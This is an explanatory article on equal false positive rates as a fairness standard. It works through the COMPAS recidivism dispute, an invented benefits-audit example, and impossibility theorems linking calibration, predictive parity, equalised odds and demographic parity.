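# Equal false positive rates as a fairness constraint in sequential decision-making

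## False positives, base rates and the dispute that made them a fairness question

Equal false positive rates are a proposed standard of fairness for rules that single people out for a burden, such as jail before trial or a tax audit. A rule's false positive rate is the share of people it singles out among those it should leave alone. The standard requires this rate to be the same in every protected group, such as each race or each sex. Some researchers call the standard predictive equality. It drew wide attention in 2016, when journalists and a software company argued over a program that American courts use to predict who will reoffend.

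Decision-making is sequential when cases arrive one after another and the decision-maker can change the rule based on earlier cases. Earlier decisions may then determine which outcomes anyone can observe, and sometimes who arrives next.

### The rates in an invented example

Suppose an agency pays benefits and some of the claims it receives contain errors. A statistical model gives each claim a risk score, which in this example is the probability that the claim contains an error. The agency has too few staff to check every claim, so it sets a threshold and flags the claims that score at or above it for checking. A check burdens the claimant even when it finds no error, because it delays the payment.

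A claim is positive if it has the condition the agency is looking for, which here means that it is incorrect, and negative if it is correct. These labels do not depend on what the agency does with the claim. An incorrect claim that the agency flags is a true positive (TP), and a correct claim that it flags is a false positive (FP). An incorrect claim that it does not flag is a false negative (FN), and a correct claim that it does not flag is a true negative (TN).

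Two groups, A and B, each submit 1,000 claims. In both groups, each score exactly matches the share of claims with that score that are incorrect. For example, of the 375 claims from group A with a score of 0.8, 300 are incorrect.

| Risk score | A: claims | A: positives | A: negatives | B: claims | B: positives | B: negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 375 | 300 | 75 | 150 | 120 | 30 |
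| 0.5 | 250 | 125 | 125 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 375 | 75 | 300 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 700 | 35 | 665 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

The base rate, the share of a group who are positives, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. If the agency flags every claim with a score of 0.8, the top row of the table holds the true and false positives, and the rows below it hold the claims that nobody checks.

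The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that the rule flags, or FP / (FP + TN). In group A, the agency flags 75 of the 500 correct claims, an FPR of 15%. In group B, it flags 30 of 800, an FPR of 3.75%. Someone who files a correct claim is therefore four times as likely to face a check in group A as in group B.

Two other rates are the same in both groups. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that the rule flags, TP / (TP + FN), and it is 60% (300 of 500 and 120 of 200). The remaining 40% is the false negative rate (FNR). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged claims that are true positives, TP / (TP + FP). It is 80%, so an inspector finds a mistake in four out of five flagged claims from either group.

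The FPR and the PPV are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of false positives, but their denominators differ. Group A's 75 false positives are 15% of its correct claims, so its FPR is 15%. They are 20% of its flagged claims, so its PPV is 80%.

The fourfold gap in FPR appears even though the agency treats a score of 0.8 the same way in both groups. Most of group B's correct claims (665 of 800) have a score of 0.05 and are never checked, while group A has no claims with that score.

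All of these rates except the base rate depend on the threshold. If the agency also checks the claims that score 0.5, it catches 85% of the incorrect claims in group A and 72.5% in group B, but the FPRs rise to 40% and about 6.9%. The PPVs also diverge, to 68% and 72.5%, although the scores are as accurate as before. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) makes the general point that a score can carry the same meaning in every group and still produce unequal PPVs at a given threshold, because the PPV depends on how each group's members are distributed across the scores above that threshold.

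### What ProPublica measured in Broward County

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a risk assessment program from Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. It scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using more than 100 factors, including age and criminal history but not race.

In May 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an article about the program. It opens with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend and dropped them when a woman ran after them. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and already had convictions for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. The program gave Borden a score of 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later Borden had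 no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse. Borden was therefore a false positive and Prater a false negative. Angwin and colleagues also reported that officials in Fort Lauderdale used such scores to set bond amounts, and that judges in nine states received risk assessments at sentencing.

Two cases cannot establish a pattern, so the journalists obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched names and birth dates to the county's criminal records. They defined reoffending as an arrest for a new crime within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The journalists treated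 both medium and high scores as flagged because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in them than in low scores. They believed they had a full two years of history for 7,214 people. The Black and white defendants among them divide as follows.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend (FP) | 805 | 349 |
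| Not flagged, reoffended (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| FPR | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| FNR | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to receive a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS gave a low score to almost half of the white defendants and 28% of the Black defendants. The charge of bias rested mainly on these two comparisons.

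### Northpointe's reply

In its 37-page *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe said that it "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Its main argument concerned the defendants with higher scores. By ProPublica's own count, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants in this group went on to reoffend, so a higher score indicated a similar risk for both. Northpointe called the gap in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores have different distributions. It also said that the errors ProPublica had counted were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". This is presumably because a judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend, so a rate that covers only people who don't reoffend can't help decide a case.

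ProPublica quoted both remarks in its answer. It granted that a group with more rearrests would have more high scores, but said this did not fully explain the difference in scores. Among Black defendants, COMPAS had flagged 59% and 51% reoffended. Among white defendants, it had flagged 35% and 39% reoffended. ProPublica also cited a regression, a statistical model that compares people who are alike in other respects. With age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending held constant, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. That finding is weaker than it looks because the regression holds only a handful of factors constant and COMPAS uses more than 100, so two defendants who match in the regression may still differ in risk.

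Three criminologists, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, sided with Northpointe on the statistical question, though they said they did not endorse COMPAS itself. Their paper, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, applied the standard test for bias in educational and psychological testing, which checks whether people with the same score have the same rate of the outcome in each group. They found that COMPAS passed. They also objected that Northpointe had built the scale for people on probation or parole, and that the journalists had forced three bands of risk into two. The first complaint is fair, but it applies equally to Broward County, which was using the scores on people awaiting trial. The second matters less than it might seem, because the disparity in false positives remains when only high scores count as flagged, and the ratio between the groups is larger. In a slightly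 smaller sample, Flores and colleagues got FPRs of 42% for Black and 22% for white defendants with ProPublica's grouping, and 14% and 5% with the stricter cut-off. The stricter cut-off does undo one of ProPublica's arguments, because at that level COMPAS flags far fewer people in both groups than actually reoffend.

### Two correct sets of figures

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the data that neither side had noticed. ProPublica had dropped people whom the county assessed after 1 April 2014, too late for a two-year follow-up, but only if they had not reoffended. This wrongly left 998 reoffenders in the data. Without them, the base rates fall to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, and the PPVs to 55% and 49%. The FPRs do not change, since they depend only on people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding stands.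 Northpointe's also stands but is slightly weaker, because the difference in PPV grows from about four percentage points to six.

A harder problem is that the records show arrests, not crimes. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, pointed out that police may arrest Black people more often than white people for the same offence, because of heavier policing in Black neighbourhoods or bias in the decision to arrest. If so, the records misstate the base rates, and some of the "true positives" are people who would not have been arrested if they were white. This uncertainty affects both sides' numbers, because both used rearrest to measure reoffending.

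Both findings hold on the shared data, though. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reanalysed about 5,000 cases and found that 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended. In the same cases, 22% of white and 42% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had a medium or high score. Chouldechova varied the cut-off and found that flagged defendants of both races reoffended at similar rates at ProPublica's cut-off and at stricter ones, while the gaps in false positive and false negative rates persisted across the range of cut-offs.

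These figures are easy to confuse, and ProPublica itself once did so. In its answer to the company, it wrote that "45 percent of black, higher risk defendants were misclassified", against 23% of comparable white defendants. Those percentages are in fact shares of the defendants who did not reoffend. The 805 Black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly flagged were 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, but 37% of the Black defendants with higher scores. The 349 white defendants it wrongly flagged were 23% of the white defendants who did not reoffend and 41% of those with higher scores. Black defendants fare much worse when the rate is calculated among people who did not reoffend, and white defendants fare slightly worse when it is calculated among people with higher scores, although both calculations count the same 1,154 wrongly flagged people.

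Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told ProPublica that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, hoped at first that a better score could satisfy both. "We thought, can we fix it?" he recalled in ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. He and his colleagues downloaded the Broward data to try. Before the end of 2016, they and three other research teams, working separately, had concluded that no score could satisfy both perspectives as long as the two groups of defendants had different base rates.

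## What equal false positive rates require, and how they differ from demographic parity and equalised odds

In the Broward County dispute, ProPublica compared defendants who did not reoffend, while Northpointe compared defendants with higher scores. Equal false positive rates turn ProPublica's comparison into a constraint on the rule:

P(flagged | negative, group A) = P(flagged | negative, group B)

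The vertical bar means "given", so each side is one group's false positive rate. The constraint applies to group averages and guarantees little about how any one person is treated. In the benefits example, the agency always checks a correct claim from group A that scores 0.8 and never checks one that scores 0.2. It could keep doing this and still meet the constraint, as long as group A's average false positive rate matched group B's.

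Exact equality is rare in practice, so researchers usually allow a tolerance. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, call a rule γ-fair if the two rates differ by at most γ. The agency's rates of 15% and 3.75% are 11.25 percentage points apart, so its rule is γ-fair only if γ is at least 0.1125. Such a tolerance is lenient when both rates are low. Rates of 1% and 4% pass at γ = 0.05, although correct claims from one group are four times as likely to be checked. The definition uses the true population rates, which a sample only approximates. With 500 correct claims from each group and a true rate of 15% in both, the observed rates would typically differ by a percentage point or two by chance.

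### One constraint, several names

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) apply equal false positive rates to bail and call the constraint predictive equality. Among defendants who would not have committed a violent crime if released, judges must detain the same share of each racial group. These defendants include some who stayed in jail, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. The name is easy to confuse with predictive parity, the equality of PPVs that Northpointe defended.

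*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalised odds, which requires both the false positive rate and the true positive rate to match across groups. Chouldechova calls this pair of conditions error rate balance, and *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* (Benger and Ligett) calls it separation. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016) named the corresponding unfairness "disparate mistreatment" and defined it in terms of misclassification rates.

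"Equal opportunity" is the most confusing name. Hardt and colleagues use it for equal true positive rates alone, while Bechavod and colleagues and Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, use it for equal false positive rates. The two uses are related because false positives in one description of a decision can be false negatives in another.

### The rival standards on the same claims

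The table applies the main standards to the agency's rule of checking every claim that scores 0.8.

| Standard | What must match across groups | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | Share of correct claims flagged | 15% | 3.75% | No |
| Equal opportunity | Share of incorrect claims flagged | 60% | 60% | Yes |
| Equalised odds | FPR and TPR | 15%, 60% | 3.75%, 60% | No |
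| Demographic parity | Share of all claims flagged | 37.5% | 15% | No |
| Predictive parity | Share of flagged claims that are incorrect | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Calibration | Share of claims at each score that are incorrect | Equals the score | Equals the score | Yes |
| Equal overall error | Share of all claims misclassified | 27.5% | 11% | No |

Equalised odds means having both equal false positive rates and equal opportunity. Neither condition implies the other, and the agency's rule satisfies only equal opportunity.

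Demographic parity ignores the true outcomes. Kearns and colleagues point out that equal false positive rates amount to demographic parity among the negatives only. The distinction matters a great deal when base rates differ. Suppose the agency raised the share of group B's claims it checks to 37.5%, to match group A, starting with the highest scores. It would have to check every claim that scored 0.2 or more and some that scored 0.05. Group B's false positive rate would rise to about 26%, well above group A's 15%, so people with correct claims in group B would now be at a disadvantage.

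Hardt and colleagues make two objections to demographic parity. It allows a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same share of each. It also rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. A flawless inspector would flag 500 claims from group A and 200 from group B, which violates demographic parity but gives both groups a false positive rate of zero. Only the second objection favours equal false positive rates over demographic parity, because the first applies to both.

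There is still a case for demographic parity. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that anyone who can see the decisions can check it, whereas checking false positive rates requires reliable data on outcomes. Demographic parity also appeals to people who think the difference in base rates is itself unjust or results from bad records. Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify in predicting reoffending.

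Two identities show how these standards relate:

share flagged = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

overall error = base rate × FNR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

If two groups have the same base rate, equalised odds guarantees demographic parity and equal overall error. Equal false positive rates alone do not, because the true positive rates may still differ. If the base rates differ, even equalised odds does not guarantee either. For example, if both groups had an FPR of 15% and a TPR of 60%, the agency would flag 37.5% of group A's claims and 24% of group B's.

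Equal overall error is a weak substitute for any of these, since a rule could satisfy it while making only false positives in one group and only false negatives in the other. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) says that few people use it because it does not separate accuracy on positives from accuracy on negatives.

Calibration applies to the score and predictive parity to the decision. As the example with the 0.5 threshold showed, a calibrated score need not give equal PPVs. Equal PPVs do not guarantee calibration either, because each PPV is an average over everyone above the threshold. Chouldechova uses a weaker form of calibration, in which each score must correspond to the same rate of positives in every group but need not equal that rate. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, so only this weaker form can apply to them.

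Even when a score is calibrated, claims that receive the same decision can be incorrect at different rates in different groups. Among the claims that the agency leaves unchecked, 32% of group A's are incorrect, compared with 9% of group B's. The claimant's group therefore helps predict whether an unchecked claim is correct, unless the claim's score is already known.

For scores, the counterpart of equal false positive rates is balance for the negative class, which requires the average score among negatives to be the same in each group. Here the average is about 0.37 in group A and 0.11 in group B. The two conditions are equivalent if the score takes only the values 0 and 1. With more values, groups can have equal averages but unequal false positive rates at a particular threshold.

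### What a rule can do and still pass

An agency that checks every claim has a false positive rate of 100% in both groups, and one that checks nothing has a rate of zero. Both satisfy the constraint exactly, as does an agency that decides whether to check each claim by tossing a coin. These rules also satisfy equalised odds, since they treat positives and negatives alike.

Bechavod and colleagues give an example in which combining two unequal rules equalises false positive rates. One rule accepts every woman who applies for a loan and rejects every man, and the other does the reverse. Each has the largest possible gap in false positive rates. If the lender picks between them with a fresh coin toss for each applicant, women and men have the same chance of being accepted, so the gap disappears.

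It is more troubling when the agency uses evidence about one group and ignores it for the other. Suppose it keeps its rule for group A but chooses 150 of group B's claims at random. On average 120 of these will be correct, so group B's false positive rate rises to 15%, the same as group A's. The agency makes the same number of checks as before, but it now catches 15% of group B's incorrect claims instead of 60%. It also needlessly checks 120 people in group B instead of 30, and nobody in group A is better off.

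False positive rates can also become equal because the agency knows less about the group with the higher rate. Suppose it loses the files for a random three-quarters of group A's claims and gives each of these the group's average score of 0.5. The scores are still calibrated and the threshold is still 0.8, but only a quarter of the claims that used to reach it still do. Group A's false positive rate therefore falls to 3.75%, the same as group B's, while its true positive rate falls to 15%, against 60% in group B. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes that worse risk estimates for Black defendants can likewise bring their false positive rate down to parity, but that the people still in detention are then "not the riskiest ones—they are simply unlucky".

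The rate can even fall when nothing changes for the people whom the rule wrongly flags. If another 500 people in group A filed correct claims with low scores, its false positive rate would drop from 15% to 7.5%, but the same 75 people would still face needless checks.

Equalised odds would rule out the random checks and the lost files, because both leave a large gap in true positive rates, but it would still allow the coin toss. Equal false positive rates are therefore at most one of several conditions that a fair rule should meet, and a rule can satisfy this condition without making accurate decisions.

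### Which decision counts as positive

Whether the constraint protects people from a burden depends on which outcomes and decisions are labelled positive. Mitchell and colleagues label their two main examples in opposite ways. In the bail example, the positive outcome is rearrest and the positive decision is detention, so a false positive is someone in jail who would not have been rearrested. In the lending example, the positive outcome is repayment and the positive decision is a loan, so a false positive is someone who receives a loan and fails to repay it. The constraint therefore equalises the rate of wrongful detention across groups in the bail example, but in the lending example it equalises the rate at which people who would not repay receive loans.

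The lender could just as well treat default as the positive outcome and refusal as the flag. A false positive would then be a creditworthy applicant whom the lender turned away. Swapping both labels turns the old false negative rate into the new false positive rate without changing any decisions.

This explains much of the confusion over "equal opportunity". Hardt and colleagues tie their standard to the "advantaged" outcome, and in their example, people who would repay a loan should have an equal chance of getting one. If refusal is the flag, this standard requires equal false positive rates. Both rest on the moral idea that people who deserve the better decision should be equally likely to get it, whatever their group.

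The meaning of a false positive depends on which decision a paper labels positive. Bechavod and colleagues call a decision positive if it reveals the true outcome, such as granting a loan or releasing a prisoner. Their false positives are therefore borrowers who default and released prisoners who reoffend. Equalising that rate does not directly help people whom a parole board should have released but didn't. Their results also hold for false negative rates, which in their labelling measure wrongful refusal and wrongful detention. The choice of label therefore affects how readers should interpret the results more than it affects the mathematics.

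Whether an error harms someone depends on the consequences of the flag as well as the label. Chouldechova mentions a risk score for people under federal supervision after conviction, which officials use to direct efforts at reducing risk. A high score may then bring help instead of a penalty, and the people with the strongest complaint are the false negatives, who miss out on that help. An undeserved loan isn't always a benefit either. Mitchell and colleagues note that a borrower who can't repay may end up with a worse credit record.

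### When records misstate what people did

The accuracy of a false positive rate depends on how accurately the data record who was truly negative. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Some defendants counted as negative in the Broward data therefore probably did reoffend, and uneven policing may distort the comparison between groups. Mitchell and colleagues observe a similar problem in lending, where banks' records omit informal loans. Immigrant communities have historically used these loans more, so the records understate how reliably people in those communities repay.

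Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, showed that such errors could conceal a larger gap in COMPAS's false positive rates just as easily as explain the observed one. To keep the analysis simple, they assumed that police made no false arrests and caught every Black defendant who reoffended, but missed some white defendants who did. They acknowledge that this assumption is implausible, and their method extends to the case where police miss Black reoffenders too.

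Suppose that white defendants really reoffended as often as Black defendants. On ProPublica's counts, about 12% of the white defendants (294 of 2,454) would then be hidden reoffenders, whom the data wrongly list as negatives. Removing them leaves 1,194 true negatives. The white false positive rate now depends on how many of the 294 COMPAS had flagged:

- If it had flagged none of them, all 349 recorded false positives would be genuine, and the rate would be 29%.
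- If it had flagged all of them, only 55 false positives would remain, and the rate would be 5%.
- If it had flagged 52% of them, the same share as among white defendants whom police did rearrest, the rate would be about 16%.

The false positive rate for Black defendants was 44.8%, so the gap is still more than 15 points in the most favourable case, and in the 52% case it grows from 21 points to about 28. The gap would shrink only if COMPAS had flagged hidden reoffenders less often than it flagged white defendants with no recorded reoffence, which seems unlikely for a score with any ability to predict crime. Under these assumptions, equal rates of reoffending would not eliminate the disparity.

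Some offences are recorded more unevenly than others. Fogliato and colleagues report limited evidence that biased enforcement plays little part in arrests for violent crime. The evidence of bias is strongest for drug crimes, where surveys suggest that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, yet Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested. An agency that equalises false positive rates measured against drug arrests may therefore leave the rates measured against actual drug offences unequal.

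### Gaps hidden inside the groups

Equality between large groups can also hide inequality within them. Mitchell and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of failed discrimination lawsuits by Black women. The women could not prove sex discrimination because white women had not suffered it, and they could not prove race discrimination because Black men had not suffered it.

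Kearns and colleagues call the statistical version of this problem fairness gerrymandering. Suppose that groups A and B are the same size, each is half men and half women, and correct claims are equally common among all four combinations of group and sex. An agency flags every man in group A and every woman in group B. The false positive rate is 50% for each group and for each sex, but it is 100% for men in group A and women in group B, and zero for everyone else.

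Kearns and colleagues compare false positive rates across a large but structured family of subgroups, such as all combinations of protected attributes. They don't include every conceivable subgroup, because any rule that makes mistakes would then be unfair to the "subgroup" of people it gets wrong. For each subgroup, they multiply the difference between its false positive rate and the overall rate by the share of the population who are negative members of the subgroup. The result must not exceed a limit, γ. A difference of 26 percentage points in a subgroup whose negatives make up 10% of the population gives 0.026. If the negatives make up only 1%, even a difference of 50 points gives just 0.005. The weighting is necessary because small samples give unreliable rates, but it also allows small minorities to be treated severely.

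Checking this standard is hard. Even 18 yes-or-no attributes give 262,144 combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for a mistreated subgroup is equivalent to a standard learning problem, roughly predicting the rule's decisions about negatives from their protected attributes alone. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always solve this problem, though methods without guarantees often work on real data.

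A follow-up by Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested whether the problem arises without anyone intending it. They trained rules on four datasets while equalising false positive rates for one protected attribute at a time, then searched for subgroups with large gaps. On three datasets, these rules left much larger subgroup gaps than rules trained to account for subgroups. On the fourth, which concerned law students and the bar exam, equalising rates on single attributes was nearly enough to prevent such gaps. All the results come from the training data, so they don't show how large the gaps would be among new people.

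Later work has focused on the shortage of data. A subgroup with 20 correct claims and an underlying false positive rate of 15% will often show a rate of 5% or 25% by chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes how, as subgroups become finer, the uncertainty in each estimated disparity eventually exceeds the disparity itself. A training method that tries to remove every apparent gap then fits noise. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) adds that fairness in most subgroups does not guarantee fairness between the large groups if some subgroups are very sparse. Exactly equal rates in every subgroup would guarantee it, because a group's false positive rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates, but an auditor with a finite sample cannot confirm exact equality.

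## Why equal false positive rates conflict with other standards

When base rates differ, no rule can equalise both the error rates that ProPublica compared and the PPVs that Northpointe defended, except degenerate rules that produce no false positives or no true positives. This follows from arithmetic, so it applies to human judges as much as to software. By the 1970s, before COMPAS existed, researchers on educational and employment tests had shown that several definitions of a fair test could not all be satisfied at once, as Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem*.

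### The identity behind the dispute

Chouldechova derived the conflict from the four counts TP, FP, FN and TN. A PPV of 80% means that every ten flagged claims contain eight true positives and two false ones, or a quarter of a false positive for each true one. In general, FP / TP equals (1 − PPV) / PPV. The number of true positives is the TPR multiplied by the number of positives, so

FP = (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR × positives

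Dividing both sides by the number of negatives turns the left side into the false positive rate. On the right it leaves positives divided by negatives, which is p / (1 − p) if p is the base rate:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

The factor p / (1 − p) is the odds that a member of the group is positive. In the benefits example, the odds are 1 in group A, where half the claims are incorrect, and 1/4 in group B, where a fifth are. With a PPV of 80% and a TPR of 60% in both groups, the identity gives

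- group A: 1 × 1/4 × 60% = 15%
- group B: 1/4 × 1/4 × 60% = 3.75%

The fourfold gap in false positive rates therefore comes entirely from the fourfold gap in odds. Any rule with equal PPVs and equal TPRs would produce the same ratio, however the agency calculated its scores.

If the FPR is instead 15% and the TPR 60% in both groups, the agency flags 300 incorrect and 75 correct claims in group A, so its PPV there is still 80%. In group B it flags 120 incorrect and 120 correct claims, so the PPV drops to 50%. Inspectors would soon notice that half their checks on group B found nothing, compared with a fifth on group A, and might start to take group B's flags less seriously.

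Because the identity links four quantities, two groups can have equal false positive rates and equal PPVs if their true positive rates differ enough. This happened when the agency lost three-quarters of group A's files, which left both groups with a PPV of 80% but very different true positive rates.

The same reasoning limits what the identity can explain about COMPAS. On ProPublica's counts, the odds of reoffending were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The ratio of false positive rates was 1.91, or 1.63 (odds) × 1.38 (true positive rates) × 0.85 (the PPV term). If COMPAS had had equal PPVs and true positive rates for both groups, the ratio would have been 1.63. Chouldechova concludes only that there must be some imbalance in the error rates when the PPVs are equal and the base rates are not. That is correct, but it doesn't mean the gap had to be as large as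 the one ProPublica found.

### The theorem about calibrated scores

A court or agency often receives a score and not a yes-or-no decision. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, asked when a score can meet three conditions at once:

- calibration within each group
- balance for the negative class, meaning that negatives have the same average score in each group
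- balance for the positive class, the same condition for positives

They proved that this is possible only if the groups have equal base rates or if the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof needs little more than a sum. If a score is calibrated, 100 claims that score 0.2 contain 20 incorrect ones, and their scores also add up to 20. Adding over all the scores, a group's total score equals its number of positives, so its average score equals its base rate. Let x be the average score among negatives and y the average among positives. Then

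(1 − p)x + py = p

For a given base rate, this equation describes a straight line. In the example, group A is at x = 0.365, y = 0.635 on its line, and group B is at x = 0.107, y = 0.571 on a different one. Balance requires both groups to have the same x and y, so both must be at the point where their lines cross. Lines for different base rates cross only at x = 0, y = 1, where prediction is perfect because every negative scores 0 and every positive scores 1.

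If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and the equation no longer prevents balance. The groups may still be at different points on the shared line, so balance isn't guaranteed. It can always be achieved by giving everyone the base rate as a score, which meets all three conditions but provides no information about individuals.

The theorem holds however the scores are produced, including by a panel of experts or a partly random procedure. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which the data must approach one of the two exceptions as the permitted violations shrink towards zero. The conflict can arise even when a designer doesn't require calibration. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that, under very general conditions, training a model only for low prediction error often makes it calibrated within groups, which makes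 unequal error rates the default.

### Keeping calibration and equalising one kind of error

Someone worried mainly about false positives might give up balance for the positive class and keep the other two conditions. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, worked out when this is possible. They call the average score among negatives the generalised false positive rate, and 1 minus the average score among positives the generalised false negative rate. For a calibrated score, these two rates rise and fall together:

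generalised FNR = (1 − p) / p × generalised FPR

Both rates are zero at the best end of this line. At the other end is the worst possible calibrated score, which gives everyone the group's base rate and so has a generalised FPR of p.

Pleiss and colleagues assume that each group's scores are already as accurate as the data allow. Equalising a rate then requires degrading the scores of the group with the lower rate. Their method picks members of that group at random and replaces their scores with the group average, which preserves calibration. They prove that no calibrated method can meet the constraint with lower error rates.

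In the benefits example, the method can't equalise generalised false positive rates. The rate is 0.365 in group A, and group B's couldn't exceed its base rate of 0.2 even if the agency discarded all of group B's scores. The method can equalise generalised false negative rates, but the agency would have to discard the scores of about 47% of group A's claims. This would raise group A's generalised false positive rate to 0.429, widening the gap between the groups in that rate from 0.26 to 0.32.

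Pleiss and colleagues found the same difficulties in real data. For COMPAS, they found no way to equalise the generalised false positive rates of Black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated. In an income dataset, they could equalise the generalised false negative rates of women and men, but the gap in generalised false positive rates grew. The constraint did little harm only in a heart disease dataset, where they equalised a weighted sum of both error rates between middle-aged and older patients, and the sums were nearly equal to begin with. They also showed that a calibrated score can't equalise two different weighted sums unless it predicts perfectly.

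They were unhappy with their own solution because it helps nobody in the worse-off group and withholds information about randomly chosen people. They instead recommended getting better data for the group with the higher error rates.

These results apply to average scores, which can move in the opposite direction from the share of people flagged. Losing group A's files raised the average score among its correct claims from 0.365 to 0.466, even though fewer of those claims reached the threshold. A calibrated score that fails Pleiss and colleagues' test may still produce decisions with equal false positive rates.

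### Adding demographic parity

Equalised odds also conflicts with demographic parity when base rates differ. The share of a group that a rule flags is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one group's share from the other's leaves

difference in share flagged = (difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR)

Demographic parity requires the left side to be zero. Since the base rates differ, TPR must equal FPR. The rule then flags positives and negatives at the same rate, so a flag gives an inspector no more information than a coin toss about whether the claim is incorrect.

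Matsui Smola and Smola prove the corresponding result for scores, along with two others. When base rates differ, no score can satisfy demographic parity at every threshold and also have each score value correspond to the same rate of positives in both groups. Calibration is a special case of this second condition, which is compatible with equal error rates at every threshold only if the score, or the rate of positives attached to it, predicts outcomes perfectly. Any two of these three families of standards therefore conflict.

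Equal false positive rates alone can be compatible with demographic parity. If the agency flagged 28% of each group with a false positive rate of 15% in both, it would catch 41% of the incorrect claims in group A and 80% in group B. It could do this with its existing scores, but only by selecting claims from group A less accurately than those scores allow.

### What the agency can still choose

No impossibility theorem rules out equal false positive rates (FPRs) on their own. An agency can give every group the same FPR, at any level it chooses, if it has scores and may use a different threshold for each group. It may need to flag a random share of the claims with the same score. For example, it could keep its threshold of 0.8 for group A and, in group B, flag every claim that scores 0.5 or more and a random 81% or so of those that score 0.2. Both groups would then have an FPR of 15%.

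Kleinberg and colleagues note that equalised odds is also attainable if calibration is not required. To bring group B to an FPR of 15% and a TPR of 60%, the agency could apply a threshold of 0.5 to a random sample of about 69% of the group's claims, flag another 10% regardless of score, and leave the rest unflagged.

| Rule | FPR, A and B | TPR, A and B | PPV, A and B | Share flagged, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
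| Threshold of 0.8 for both | 15%, 3.75% | 60%, 60% | 80%, 80% | 37.5%, 15% |
| Same threshold, A's files lost | 3.75%, 3.75% | 15%, 60% | 80%, 80% | 9%, 15% |
| Separate thresholds | 15%, 15% | 60%, 81% | 80%, 57% | 37.5%, 28% |
| Equalised odds | 15%, 15% | 60%, 60% | 80%, 50% | 37.5%, 24% |
| Equal FPR and equal shares | 15%, 15% | 41%, 80% | 73%, 57% | 28%, 28% |
| Random checks on 28% | 28%, 28% | 28%, 28% | 50%, 20% | 28%, 28% |

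All of this assumes a single rule and a known, stable population. When cases arrive one at a time, an uneven arrival order creates a separate obstacle, and base rates may shift if people respond to the rule.

The agency has less freedom if it must apply one threshold to everybody. *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) assumes that a given score indicates the same risk in both groups, that higher scores indicate higher risk, and that one group makes up a steadily larger share of people as the score rises. Under these assumptions, the group with the higher base rate has the higher false positive rate and the lower false negative rate at every shared threshold that flags some people but not everyone.

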